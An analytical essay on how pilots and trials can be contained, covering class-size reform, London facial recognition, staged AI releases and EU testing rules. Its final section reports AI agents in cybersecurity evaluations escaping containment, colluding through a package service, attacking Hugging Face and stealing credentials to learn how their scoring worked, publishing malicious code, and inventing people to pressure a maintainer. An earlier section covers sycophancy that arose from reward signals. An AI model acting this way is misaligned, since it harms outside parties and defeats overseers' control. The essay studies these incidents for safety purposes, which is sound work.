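In the late 1980s, Tennessee's STAR experiment randomly assigned young pupils to classes of 13 to 17 or of 22 to 25. Those in the small classes scored higher on tests. Laws to limit class sizes then became popular, and *Class size and student outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) counts at least 24 states that have required or rewarded smaller classes in recent decades. In 1996 California cut classes in the first years of school from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. Its new classes were only a little smaller than Tennessee's large ones.

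The programme created 25,000 teaching posts in two years, and schools filled many of them with people who lacked experience or full certification. Some experienced teachers left poor districts for the new posts in richer ones. STAR could not have revealed these effects, because it compared large and small classes while the supply of teachers stayed the same.

*Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) estimates that California's smaller classes raised schools' average scores by 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. The gap between these gains and the Kenyan ones is wider than it looks, because the Californian gains are measured in standard deviations of school averages, which vary less than individual pupils' scores. In school-level units, the charity's schools in Kenya gained about 0.33. Having a first-year teacher in California lowered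 scores by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.07 in reading, so a child who moved into a smaller class with a new teacher gained nothing on average. Jepsen and Rivkin's earlier paper, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, found that worse teaching cancelled some or all of the benefit in schools with mostly Black pupils. The problem faded within a few years as the new teachers gained experience.

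*Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms* finds that California's programme produced a large gain from smaller classes and an even larger one from pupils who moved from private to state schools because of them. If that is right, the programme did not fail, and one of its benefits appeared only at scale. A small pilot would have missed that benefit, as it would have missed the shortage of teachers.

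The estimates vary so much partly because the reform was hard to study. California had no statewide tests until the 1997–98 school year, so nobody had measured how pupils were doing beforehand. Most schools also joined within two years, which left few to compare them with. The state therefore learned much less than it could have from a reform that cost billions of dollars.

### Drawing lots for whole markets

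The French design can also be used in other trials to account for effects on outsiders. Organisers choose by lot which markets or districts get the programme, then compare everyone in those areas, including people it didn't help, with everyone in the other areas. Each area must be large enough for the effects to stay inside it. In France they mostly did, since only 17% of the young people who found work had to move for it. Effects would be more likely to spread between school districts, because a district with new posts can hire teachers from the district next door. A trial of class sizes might therefore need areas as large as a city and its suburbs.

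Such trials have to be bigger because people in one market have much in common, such as the closure of a local factory. Each additional person from the same market therefore adds less information than a person from a new one. Statisticians multiply the required number of people by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people studied in each market and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. If m is 100 and ρ is only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. A trial that would have needed 2,000 people now needs about 6,000, spread over 60 markets.

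A larger trial also exposes more people to any harm, and its organisers find it harder to prevent other policies from interfering. The French trial covered about half the country. In July 2008, during the trial, the ministry launched a separate and more profitable counselling scheme. The agencies almost entirely dropped the trial to work on the new scheme, which also enrolled people from the comparison group, so the researchers had to discard the last three monthly groups of job seekers.

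Even this design would miss some effects. The Kenyan union was responding to a national programme, and it might have ignored a trial in thirty districts. Bold and colleagues probably detected the effect only because the government began hiring nationally while their trial was still running.

### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police first used it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and by early 2019 had deployed it ten times in what it called trials. Officers could stop and arrest people the system picked out, so the trials could have the same consequences for passers-by as ordinary policing.

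Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials of live facial recognition. In July 2019 they reported that they could confirm as correct only eight of the 42 matches they were able to assess. They thought a court might well find the deployments unlawful, and they called for the trials to stop until their concerns were addressed. The Met called the report unbalanced. In January 2020 it announced that it would start using the technology in everyday operations.

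The pilot was evaluated, but the evaluation didn't determine whether it continued. Continuing was not necessarily a mistake, since the system appears to have improved a great deal. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than 3 million faces, recorded ten false alerts and made 962 arrests, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's revised policy by the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch and by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after the system mistook him for his brother. But better accuracy doesn't address the objection to police scanning millions of faces to find a few suspects, and it may make the police want to scan more.

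The Met then ran another pilot, fixing 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, in October 2025 to replace the usual police van. Early in 2026 it said it would evaluate the pilot in the coming months and had no plans to put permanent cameras elsewhere (Computer Weekly, *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*). By June it had decided to install cameras in the West End and Soho before the end of the year and extend them across London from 2027 (Computer Weekly, *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, 2026). The Met describes the new cameras as movable.

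The Met credits the Croydon pilot with more than 170 arrests and a fall in crime, which it had earlier put at 12%. The fall alone is weak evidence, because crime might have fallen without the cameras. A comparison with similar areas that had none would have been far more useful. The arrests are better evidence that the system finds wanted people, but Croydon may be an unrepresentative site. The Met chooses busy places with a lot of crime, and elsewhere the police have scanned many more faces for each arrest:

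| Place | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, six-month pilot | 470,000 | 170 | 2,800 |
| Westminster, 2025 | 1,000,000 | 147 | 6,800 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, one year | 406,001 | 26 | 15,600 |
| Suffolk, three operations in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | 20,600 |

The Westminster figures come from *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and those for Hampshire and Suffolk from *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, both published by Biometric Update. Watchlists and equipment differ between forces, so the ratios are only a rough guide. The first two rows matter most for the Met's plans, because the West End is in Westminster, where the Met's vans scanned more than twice as many faces per arrest as the cameras in Croydon.

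Parliament has still not passed a law specifically on police use of the technology. In November, ten years after the first trial, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) that it intends to introduce one, with an independent oversight body. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that result from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, so Parliament will have to legislate without that information.

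### How a pilot becomes hard to end

Money already spent is one cause of lock-in. People are often reluctant to abandon something they have paid for, even when keeping it makes no sense. But keeping a bad purchase can also be rational. Suppose a camera system costs £10 million to install and £1 million a year to run, and brings benefits worth £1.5 million a year for ten years. It is not worth buying, because it costs £20 million in total and returns £15 million. Once it is installed, however, its benefits exceed its running costs by £500,000 a year, so an honest reviewer would recommend keeping it.

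Organisers can reduce this problem by renting or borrowing equipment until they have the results. Suffolk's police, for instance, borrowed a van and cameras from another force. By contrast, in January 2026 the national government committed £11.6 million to buying and coordinating live facial recognition, and more than £26 million to a national facial recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*.

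A pilot also creates jobs and contracts, and the people who hold them will usually want it to continue. Their reasons can be understandable. The 18,000 Kenyan teachers had families to support, and a police officer who has seen the cameras catch a dangerous man may sincerely think it reckless to switch them off.

Users come to rely on a pilot too, especially if it replaces something. Computer Weekly reported that the Met was greatly expanding facial recognition as it prepared to lose 1,700 officers and staff. If the force later gave up the cameras, it would no longer have those people to do the work. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, already argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The public may also get used to being scanned, as Rowley says it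 has got used to security cameras.

These pressures build up slowly, in line with Collingridge's control dilemma, and are strongest when nobody has set a rule for stopping the pilot. Without such a rule, somebody has to take the blame for ending it, while letting it run requires no decision.

### Whether the safeguards hold

An expiry date reverses this default, because the pilot ends unless somebody renews it. The Kenyan programme had an expiry date, since the government hired its 18,000 teachers in October 2010 on two-year contracts that could not be renewed. But in September 2011, less than halfway through the contracts, it made the teachers permanent. Laws with expiry dates have a mixed record. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapsed on schedule in 2004, but in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers due to expire under the Patriot Act. An expiry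 date is useful because it forces a decision, but the better-organised side may win.

Stopping criteria fixed in advance can work well, but they have to concern the effect in dispute. In the RotaTeq vaccine trial, an independent board knew how many cases of bowel blockage should make it consider stopping. If the Met had promised to end the Croydon pilot after a certain number of false alerts, the pilot would have passed easily, with only one reported in six months, but the Met would still not have known whether the cameras reduced crime. A promise to remove the cameras unless crime fell clearly further than in similar areas would have tested that. The pilot would then have needed more than six months, because crime in a single area varies a good deal by chance.

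Independent evaluation has a poor record in these cases, mainly because the results came too late. In Kenya the government made the teachers permanent a month before researchers gave pupils the final tests. In France the ministry launched its rival scheme a month before the first follow-up survey. In London the critical report came out before everyday use began, but the Met could ignore it. Independent evaluation is of little use unless decision-makers must wait for the results and give public reasons for rejecting them.

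Organisers can also set aside money at the start to pay for removal. American oil companies have to post bonds towards the cost of plugging their wells, though the bonds have often been far too small. In a pilot like Croydon, taking down the 15 cameras would cost little, but the fund would also have to cover the larger expense of restoring whatever the cameras had replaced, including police officers' salaries.

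Police forces can pause their use of facial recognition. Essex Police did so in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident operations could resume. The British government wants the new oversight body to be able to order such a pause. The body would find it easier to use that power against a popular scheme if it had announced beforehand what results would lead it to act.

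## Whether a worldwide AI release can be contained

An AI company can often withdraw a model simply by changing which version its computers run, whereas a police force that gives up facial recognition has to find officers to do the work. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its chatbot ChatGPT within days, but by then it had reached users all over the world.

The argument that nobody can contain a worldwide release has five premises. A release reaches millions of people at once, so no small group encounters the dangers first. Everyone uses the same model and encounters the same flaws. Some effects, such as those on jobs or schools, appear only when a whole society uses the technology. If the developer publishes the model, people copy it and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that holds its model back gains little, because a rival soon releases one just as good.

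How well these premises hold depends largely on how the developer distributes the model. Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests to the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

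| Step the developer could take | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a few users | Possible | Possible only until one of them shares the weights |
| Correct a fault | Reaches every user within hours or days | Reaches only people who download the new version |
| Switch off a feature | Works unless users find a way round it | Users can retrain the model to restore it |
| Hold back a region | Works imperfectly | Fails once the weights are online anywhere |
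| Withdraw the model | Ends its use | Ends only the official download |

### The flattering update

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that for so many people "a single default can't capture every preference". An update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, caused it to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

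According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick, but everyone had already received the faulty version, so it limited only how long people used it. It also could not undo anything people had done on the model's encouragement.

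OpenAI had first run an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the chatbot. These users seemed to like the new version. A larger trial would probably have produced the same result with more confidence, because people often like flattery and the test measured what they liked. The training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added users' ratings to the signals that reward the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

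Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured it, and the company trusted users' ratings over the testers' impressions. If somebody had checked a few hundred conversations from the trial for bad advice, the small group might well have been enough to reveal the problem. The flattery was therefore not an effect that appears only at scale, and it is weak evidence that a hosted release cannot be contained.

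OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. In some cases it also plans an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers at least know they are in a test, which users in an A/B test may not. But people who enjoy trying new software may be hard to mislead, and they could miss a fault that mainly harms people in distress.

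Shared flaws can also be easier to fix, as in automated cars, because one correction reaches everyone. The correction becomes harder to make once people are attached to the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, including some who missed the old model's warmth. The company responded by restoring it for paying customers within days.

### A first stage that lasts a few days

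On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model would go to a limited set of organisations that day. All paying ChatGPT users, and developers who build on OpenAI's models, would get it over the following days. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had classified the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

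A stage lasting a few days can reveal frequent faults but shows very little about rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people each have 20 conversations a day with a new model for three days, for a total of 600,000 conversations. If none leads to serious harm, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the rate of such harm is no higher than 1 in 200,000 conversations. If 500 million people then had ten conversations a week each, a harm at that rate would occur 25,000 times a week. Astra has fewer users than that, since it went to paying customers, but its next stage could still cause many harms that are too rare for the first to detect.

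The first users also differ from later ones. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the design company Canva was among the organisations with early access, and that its head of AI products praised the results. Canva's staff could tell OpenAI how well the model handles design work, but they were unlikely to find out how it answers a lonely teenager or whether people who rely on it for a year become worse at their jobs.

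Astra runs with a monitor that checks its reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. If such interruptions were common, a few organisations using Astra first would have run into them within hours, and OpenAI could have adjusted the monitor before it affected millions of people.

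But OpenAI announced the second stage before anyone had results from the first, so this was closer to following a timetable than to scaling up. The company could still have changed its mind, and it had been more cautious earlier, when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It also limited the most dangerous ability, advanced cybersecurity work, to a small group of testers at first. A programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend this access to more defenders. OpenAI gave no date for that extension, so the testers' results could still affect it. That makes the cybersecurity restriction a more convincing case of staged exposure than the few days' head start.

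A restricted ability is still in the model, however, so the restriction works only if users cannot get around it with a prompt, known as a jailbreak. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including programs that look for misuse across several conversations, so the true figure should be lower. But an attacker who finds a working method can publish it for others to use until OpenAI blocks it.

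The product also changes after the trial. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots" to Astra's system card, its published safety report. Dots are always-on agents, which are programs that use the model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Whatever the first organisations learned from using Astra in early September was weaker evidence about agents that run all day.

### No comparison group

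If every school in a country gets the same chatbot in the same week and pupils' writing gets worse over the next two years, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is the cause. A new curriculum or a shortage of teachers could also explain the decline. Researchers would normally compare these pupils with others who had not used the chatbot, but a simultaneous release leaves few such pupils, and those few may be unusual, for instance because their parents distrust computers.

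An A/B test loses its comparison group when the company gives everyone the new version, but the company could keep that group for longer. If OpenAI had left a random 1% of its 500 million users on an older model for a year, it would have had five million people to compare with the rest, enough to detect slow effects such as growing dependence. The older model would have to be safe enough to keep, and some people would resent not getting the new one.

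Even this would miss effects on people other than the user. A translator can lose work to a chatbot she has never used, and a pupil using the older model may have a teacher who has changed the homework because of the newer one. To measure these effects, researchers have to compare whole places, as they did in the French trial of help for job seekers.

Bans and delays sometimes create a comparison group by accident. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians increased their use of tools that bypass online blocks. The ban probably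 supplied a comparison group for only about two days, which is far too short to show an effect on skills or jobs.

A delayed launch lasts longer but is often a poor comparison. Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and to people in the EU in July. By then people in the EU could already use ChatGPT, so a researcher comparing the two groups would have measured the effect of one more chatbot. Google also did not choose the places at random, and the EU differs from the United States in many ways that affect work and schooling.

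There are also too few countries. In a trial that compares whole areas, data from k areas is worth at most as much as data from k/ρ unrelated people, however many people each area contains. Here ρ measures how alike the people in one area are. If ρ is 0.02, data from five countries is worth at most as much as data from 250 unrelated people, even if each country has ten million users. At the same ρ, the 235 job markets in the French trial would be worth up to 11,750 people.

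A developer that wanted to study effects on schools could therefore divide a country into a few hundred districts and randomly choose the order in which they get a new model. This is technically easy with a hosted model, though some people would get round the restriction. The harder problem is that if rival developers don't hold back too, people in the waiting districts will use a rival's chatbot, and the trial will compare two chatbots. Only a government could make every developer wait. Districts are also too small for studying effects on national politics or on the text that everybody reads online, because those effects would cross district borders.

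### Weights that anyone can copy

The best-known staged release of an open-weight model is that of OpenAI's GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the largest in November. Between releases it worked with outside researchers to look for misuse, and in November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

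OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 increased the model's ability at each stage instead of the number of users, since anyone could download each version. OpenAI could have stopped after any stage, but it could not have withdrawn a version it had already released. Releasing a small version might also have revealed nothing about the dangers of a larger one, if people could misuse the model only once it wrote well enough to fool readers. GPT-2 turned out to be too weak to do much damage, so its harmless record is poor evidence about the staged release of a stronger model.

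Restricting who receives the weights does not work reliably either, because recipients can pass them on. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them online for everyone.

Like a gene drive, a published AI model cannot be recalled, but people have to choose to copy it, whereas a gene drive spreads by itself. Governments can take legal action against those people, for example by fining a company that keeps using a banned model, but they can do little about a criminal who runs the model at home.

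*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, addresses this difference. It bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that could foreseeably do so because their developers left out adequate safeguards. Developers must also correct misuse that they observe or hear about. According to the preamble, these corrections must be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system, for example as an open-source release.

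Under this provision alone, the developers who have given up the most control have the fewest obligations. A containment condition that lapses when containment is impossible has the same odd result. But the regulation also requires safeguards before release, so it is best read as requiring more beforehand from a developer who will be unable to correct a model later. That could include withholding the weights for a while and offering the model as a hosted service first, to see how people misuse it.

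### How many months a restriction lasts

Holding back a model does not contain its abilities if somebody else releases a model with the same ones. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners under Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The partners could use it to repair software before attackers had anything similar.

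Machine Herald (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to the model despite the restriction. If that is right, containment failed, but Anthropic could correct the failure by cutting the group off. It would have had no way to correct it if the group had stolen the weights.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's restriction instead of undercutting it, which does not quite fit the argument about rivals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the restriction "fear-based marketing". He then announced that OpenAI would offer its model GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders", who have to prove their credentials and explain what they want it for. But OpenAI's decision depended on its own judgement of the risk, and a developer of open-weight models might judge differently.

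Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier.

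These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model.

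If the general four-month lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model of similar overall ability would appear around January 2027, or around May if the true lag is twice as long. One that matched Astra in cybersecurity, the ability that OpenAI restricted, would appear in March or April. Open-weight models might take longer than average to match a restricted model, because developers often train a new model partly on a stronger model's answers, and they cannot collect answers from a model they cannot use. But nobody monitors an open-weight model, so when one catches up, the restriction on the hosted model loses most of its value at once.

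A six-month delay is useful if people use it to prepare. Software companies can find and fix flaws in that time, though hospitals and small firms are often slow to install the fixes. The delay matters less for harms that nobody can prepare for. With GPT-2, the delay was also about six months. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model six months after OpenAI announced it, while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

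### The European rules for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act regulates some small tests more tightly than the worldwide release of a chatbot. Article 60 covers tests of "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions, which means on real people outside a laboratory and before the system goes on sale. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), it covers systems used in areas such as biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure. A company that wants to try out a program for ranking job applicants on real applicants has to meet these conditions, among others:

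- It must submit a testing plan to the national authority and register the test. As The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains, 30 days without an answer count as approval, unless national law requires an explicit one.
- The test may last only as long as it needs to, and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and gives its reasons.
- The people in the test must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time.
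- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem at once or else suspend or end the test, and it must have a procedure for recalling the system.

This comes close to a legal definition of a contained trial. The time limit would have stopped the Metropolitan Police from calling its use of facial recognition a trial for more than three years. Treating silence as approval is not unusually lax, since an American drug company can likewise begin its first human trial 30 days after applying if the FDA does not object.

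The rule on reversal protects people less than it seems to. An employer can disregard a bad ranking before offering somebody the job, but once another applicant has started work, reversing the ranking does little for the person who lost out. A chatbot company could delete an answer, but that would not undo the effect on someone who had already acted on it.

The 2026 regulation left these conditions unchanged and extended Article 60 to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft under their own rules. Those rules must include the time limit and most of the other conditions in Article 60, but they need not include the condition that outputs can be reversed and disregarded. This omission has a practical reason, since nobody can reverse a car's braking, but it means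 the condition is missing where a wrong output is most likely to kill somebody. The regulation relies instead on a testing plan that the authority has agreed to, existing safety law for these products and a general duty to protect health and safety.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under a different part of the Act. The developers of the most powerful ones must test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These developers can open a new chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without an authority's approval, although a company needs approval to try a ranking program on two hundred job applicants. The chatbot's release also does not have to start with a small group or have an end date.

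This difference can be partly defended, because job applicants have little choice about the program that ranks them, while people choose to use a chatbot. An employer who used a general-purpose model to rank applicants would come under the high-risk rules. This defence does not cover a translator who loses work to a chatbot without using one. Article 60 would also suit her case poorly, because nobody could ask for consent from everyone whose job a chatbot might affect. It would be easier to require a first stage of release long enough for someone outside the company to examine the results.

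For now the EU relies mainly on its power to act after a release. The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can inspect them, fine the developer and order a system off the market. If a national authority asks it to step in, it has up to four months to say whether it will, though it can act sooner on its own initiative. OpenAI noticed and withdrew its flattering update in five days, so people would still have depended on the company to fix a fault of that kind. If the model were open-weight, people could easily download copies within four months, and the AI Office could not delete those copies by order.

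## AI tests that affected systems outside the test

An unreleased AI model can harm people outside the company that made it. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that models under test had acted against real organisations or people. The models were taking cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into computer systems so that testers can learn how dangerous it would be if misused.

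### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, on 898 hacking tasks. The models ran as unsupervised agents. OpenAI meant to cut the agents off from the internet, its own infrastructure and one another, but it let them use a shared service that supplied software packages.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, took credentials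 and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of the agents involved had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

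Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken in, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's systems led its staff to stolen credentials, and a day later the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

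OpenAI concedes that some earlier signs could have triggered a response. Agents in training began leaving one another notes in May, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were communicating through the package service, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken control of it, closed the gaps it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. A stopping rule set in advance, like the one in the RotaTeq vaccine trial, could have spared the staff on call from judging how serious the June alert was.

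METR's counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it points out.

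### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

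In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry's security systems removed it. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

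Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a check of a thousand runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Even the full review missed a set of transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in that set, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to think the internet was part of the simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. This is more worrying than an operational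 failure, because engineers can quickly correct a setting, but that would not stop a model from being reckless elsewhere.

### A British test with the internet switched on

*Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI kept the agents away from its own systems, as it intended, but in ten of the runs they took 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

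The actions took place over about three days. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which is about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. This rate is far higher than the one in Anthropic's review, but the two figures measure different things. AISI gave every agent internet access, set a very hard task, and counted attempts as well as successes. Its runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent left behind.

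AISI's precautions protected AISI. The people outside depended on their own caution, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow.

### When the ability under test can defeat the containment

A test of an AI model's hacking ability measures how well the model gets past software, but software is also what contains the model. The better the model performs, the less its testers can trust the barrier. In most other trials, containment does not depend on how well the technology works. A fence around a plot of maize, for example, is no weaker if the maize grows well. Testers of a hacking model also cannot know beforehand how strong the barrier has to be, since they are running the test partly to find out.

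A self-sustaining gene drive resembles an AI agent in that the ability that makes it useful, spreading, also makes it hard to contain. But an agent tries one route after another and can pass on what it finds, while a mosquito gets through a torn net by chance. Testers of AI agents therefore can't dismiss a flaw as too obscure to be found.

OpenAI's case fits this argument best, because its agents had to find unknown flaws to get out. Anthropic's models left by an open path and then used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a properly sealed environment would probably have contained them.

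These tests also had fewer protections than a public release would. Testers switch off the filters that block hacking requests because they want to measure everything the model can do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in a commercial product could cut a model's tendency to attack outside its task to less than 1% of the rate in the evaluation. Drug companies start trials with the smallest dose and the closest monitoring. AI developers could partly copy this by starting with short runs and checking for problems before each extension. OpenAI had let some agents work far longer than its customers' agents can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Starting with shorter runs and checks might have revealed the problem while few agents were involved.

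### Isolation against realism

Testers could have prevented all three sets of incidents by disconnecting the machines from the internet. But real attackers can download tools and look things up, so a model tested offline may seem less capable than it is, and its developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Testing the model online avoids this mistake but puts at risk people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer in AISI's case.

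Isolation also makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did it only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may be dangerous, or they may have understood that nobody could get hurt. A test on the live internet could help settle this, but it could also harm real people. Geoengineers have a similar problem, because field tests small enough to be safe are too small to be informative.

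Partial realism also caused problems in Anthropic's tests. The scenarios were lifelike enough that a real company could pass for an invented one, and the prompts didn't limit where the models could search. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had listed the systems in scope. Testers should give clear instructions, since doing so takes almost no effort, but AISI is right that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

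A compromise is to give the model an offline copy of what it needs. OpenAI has adopted offline environments, as it explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. AISI is instead adding finer control over what its agents can reach online, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

Monitoring helps only if it allows staff to act before the harm is done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a pause after an hour would have prevented most of that. The same pause would have come too late for the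 package Mythos 5 published, which was online for about an hour.

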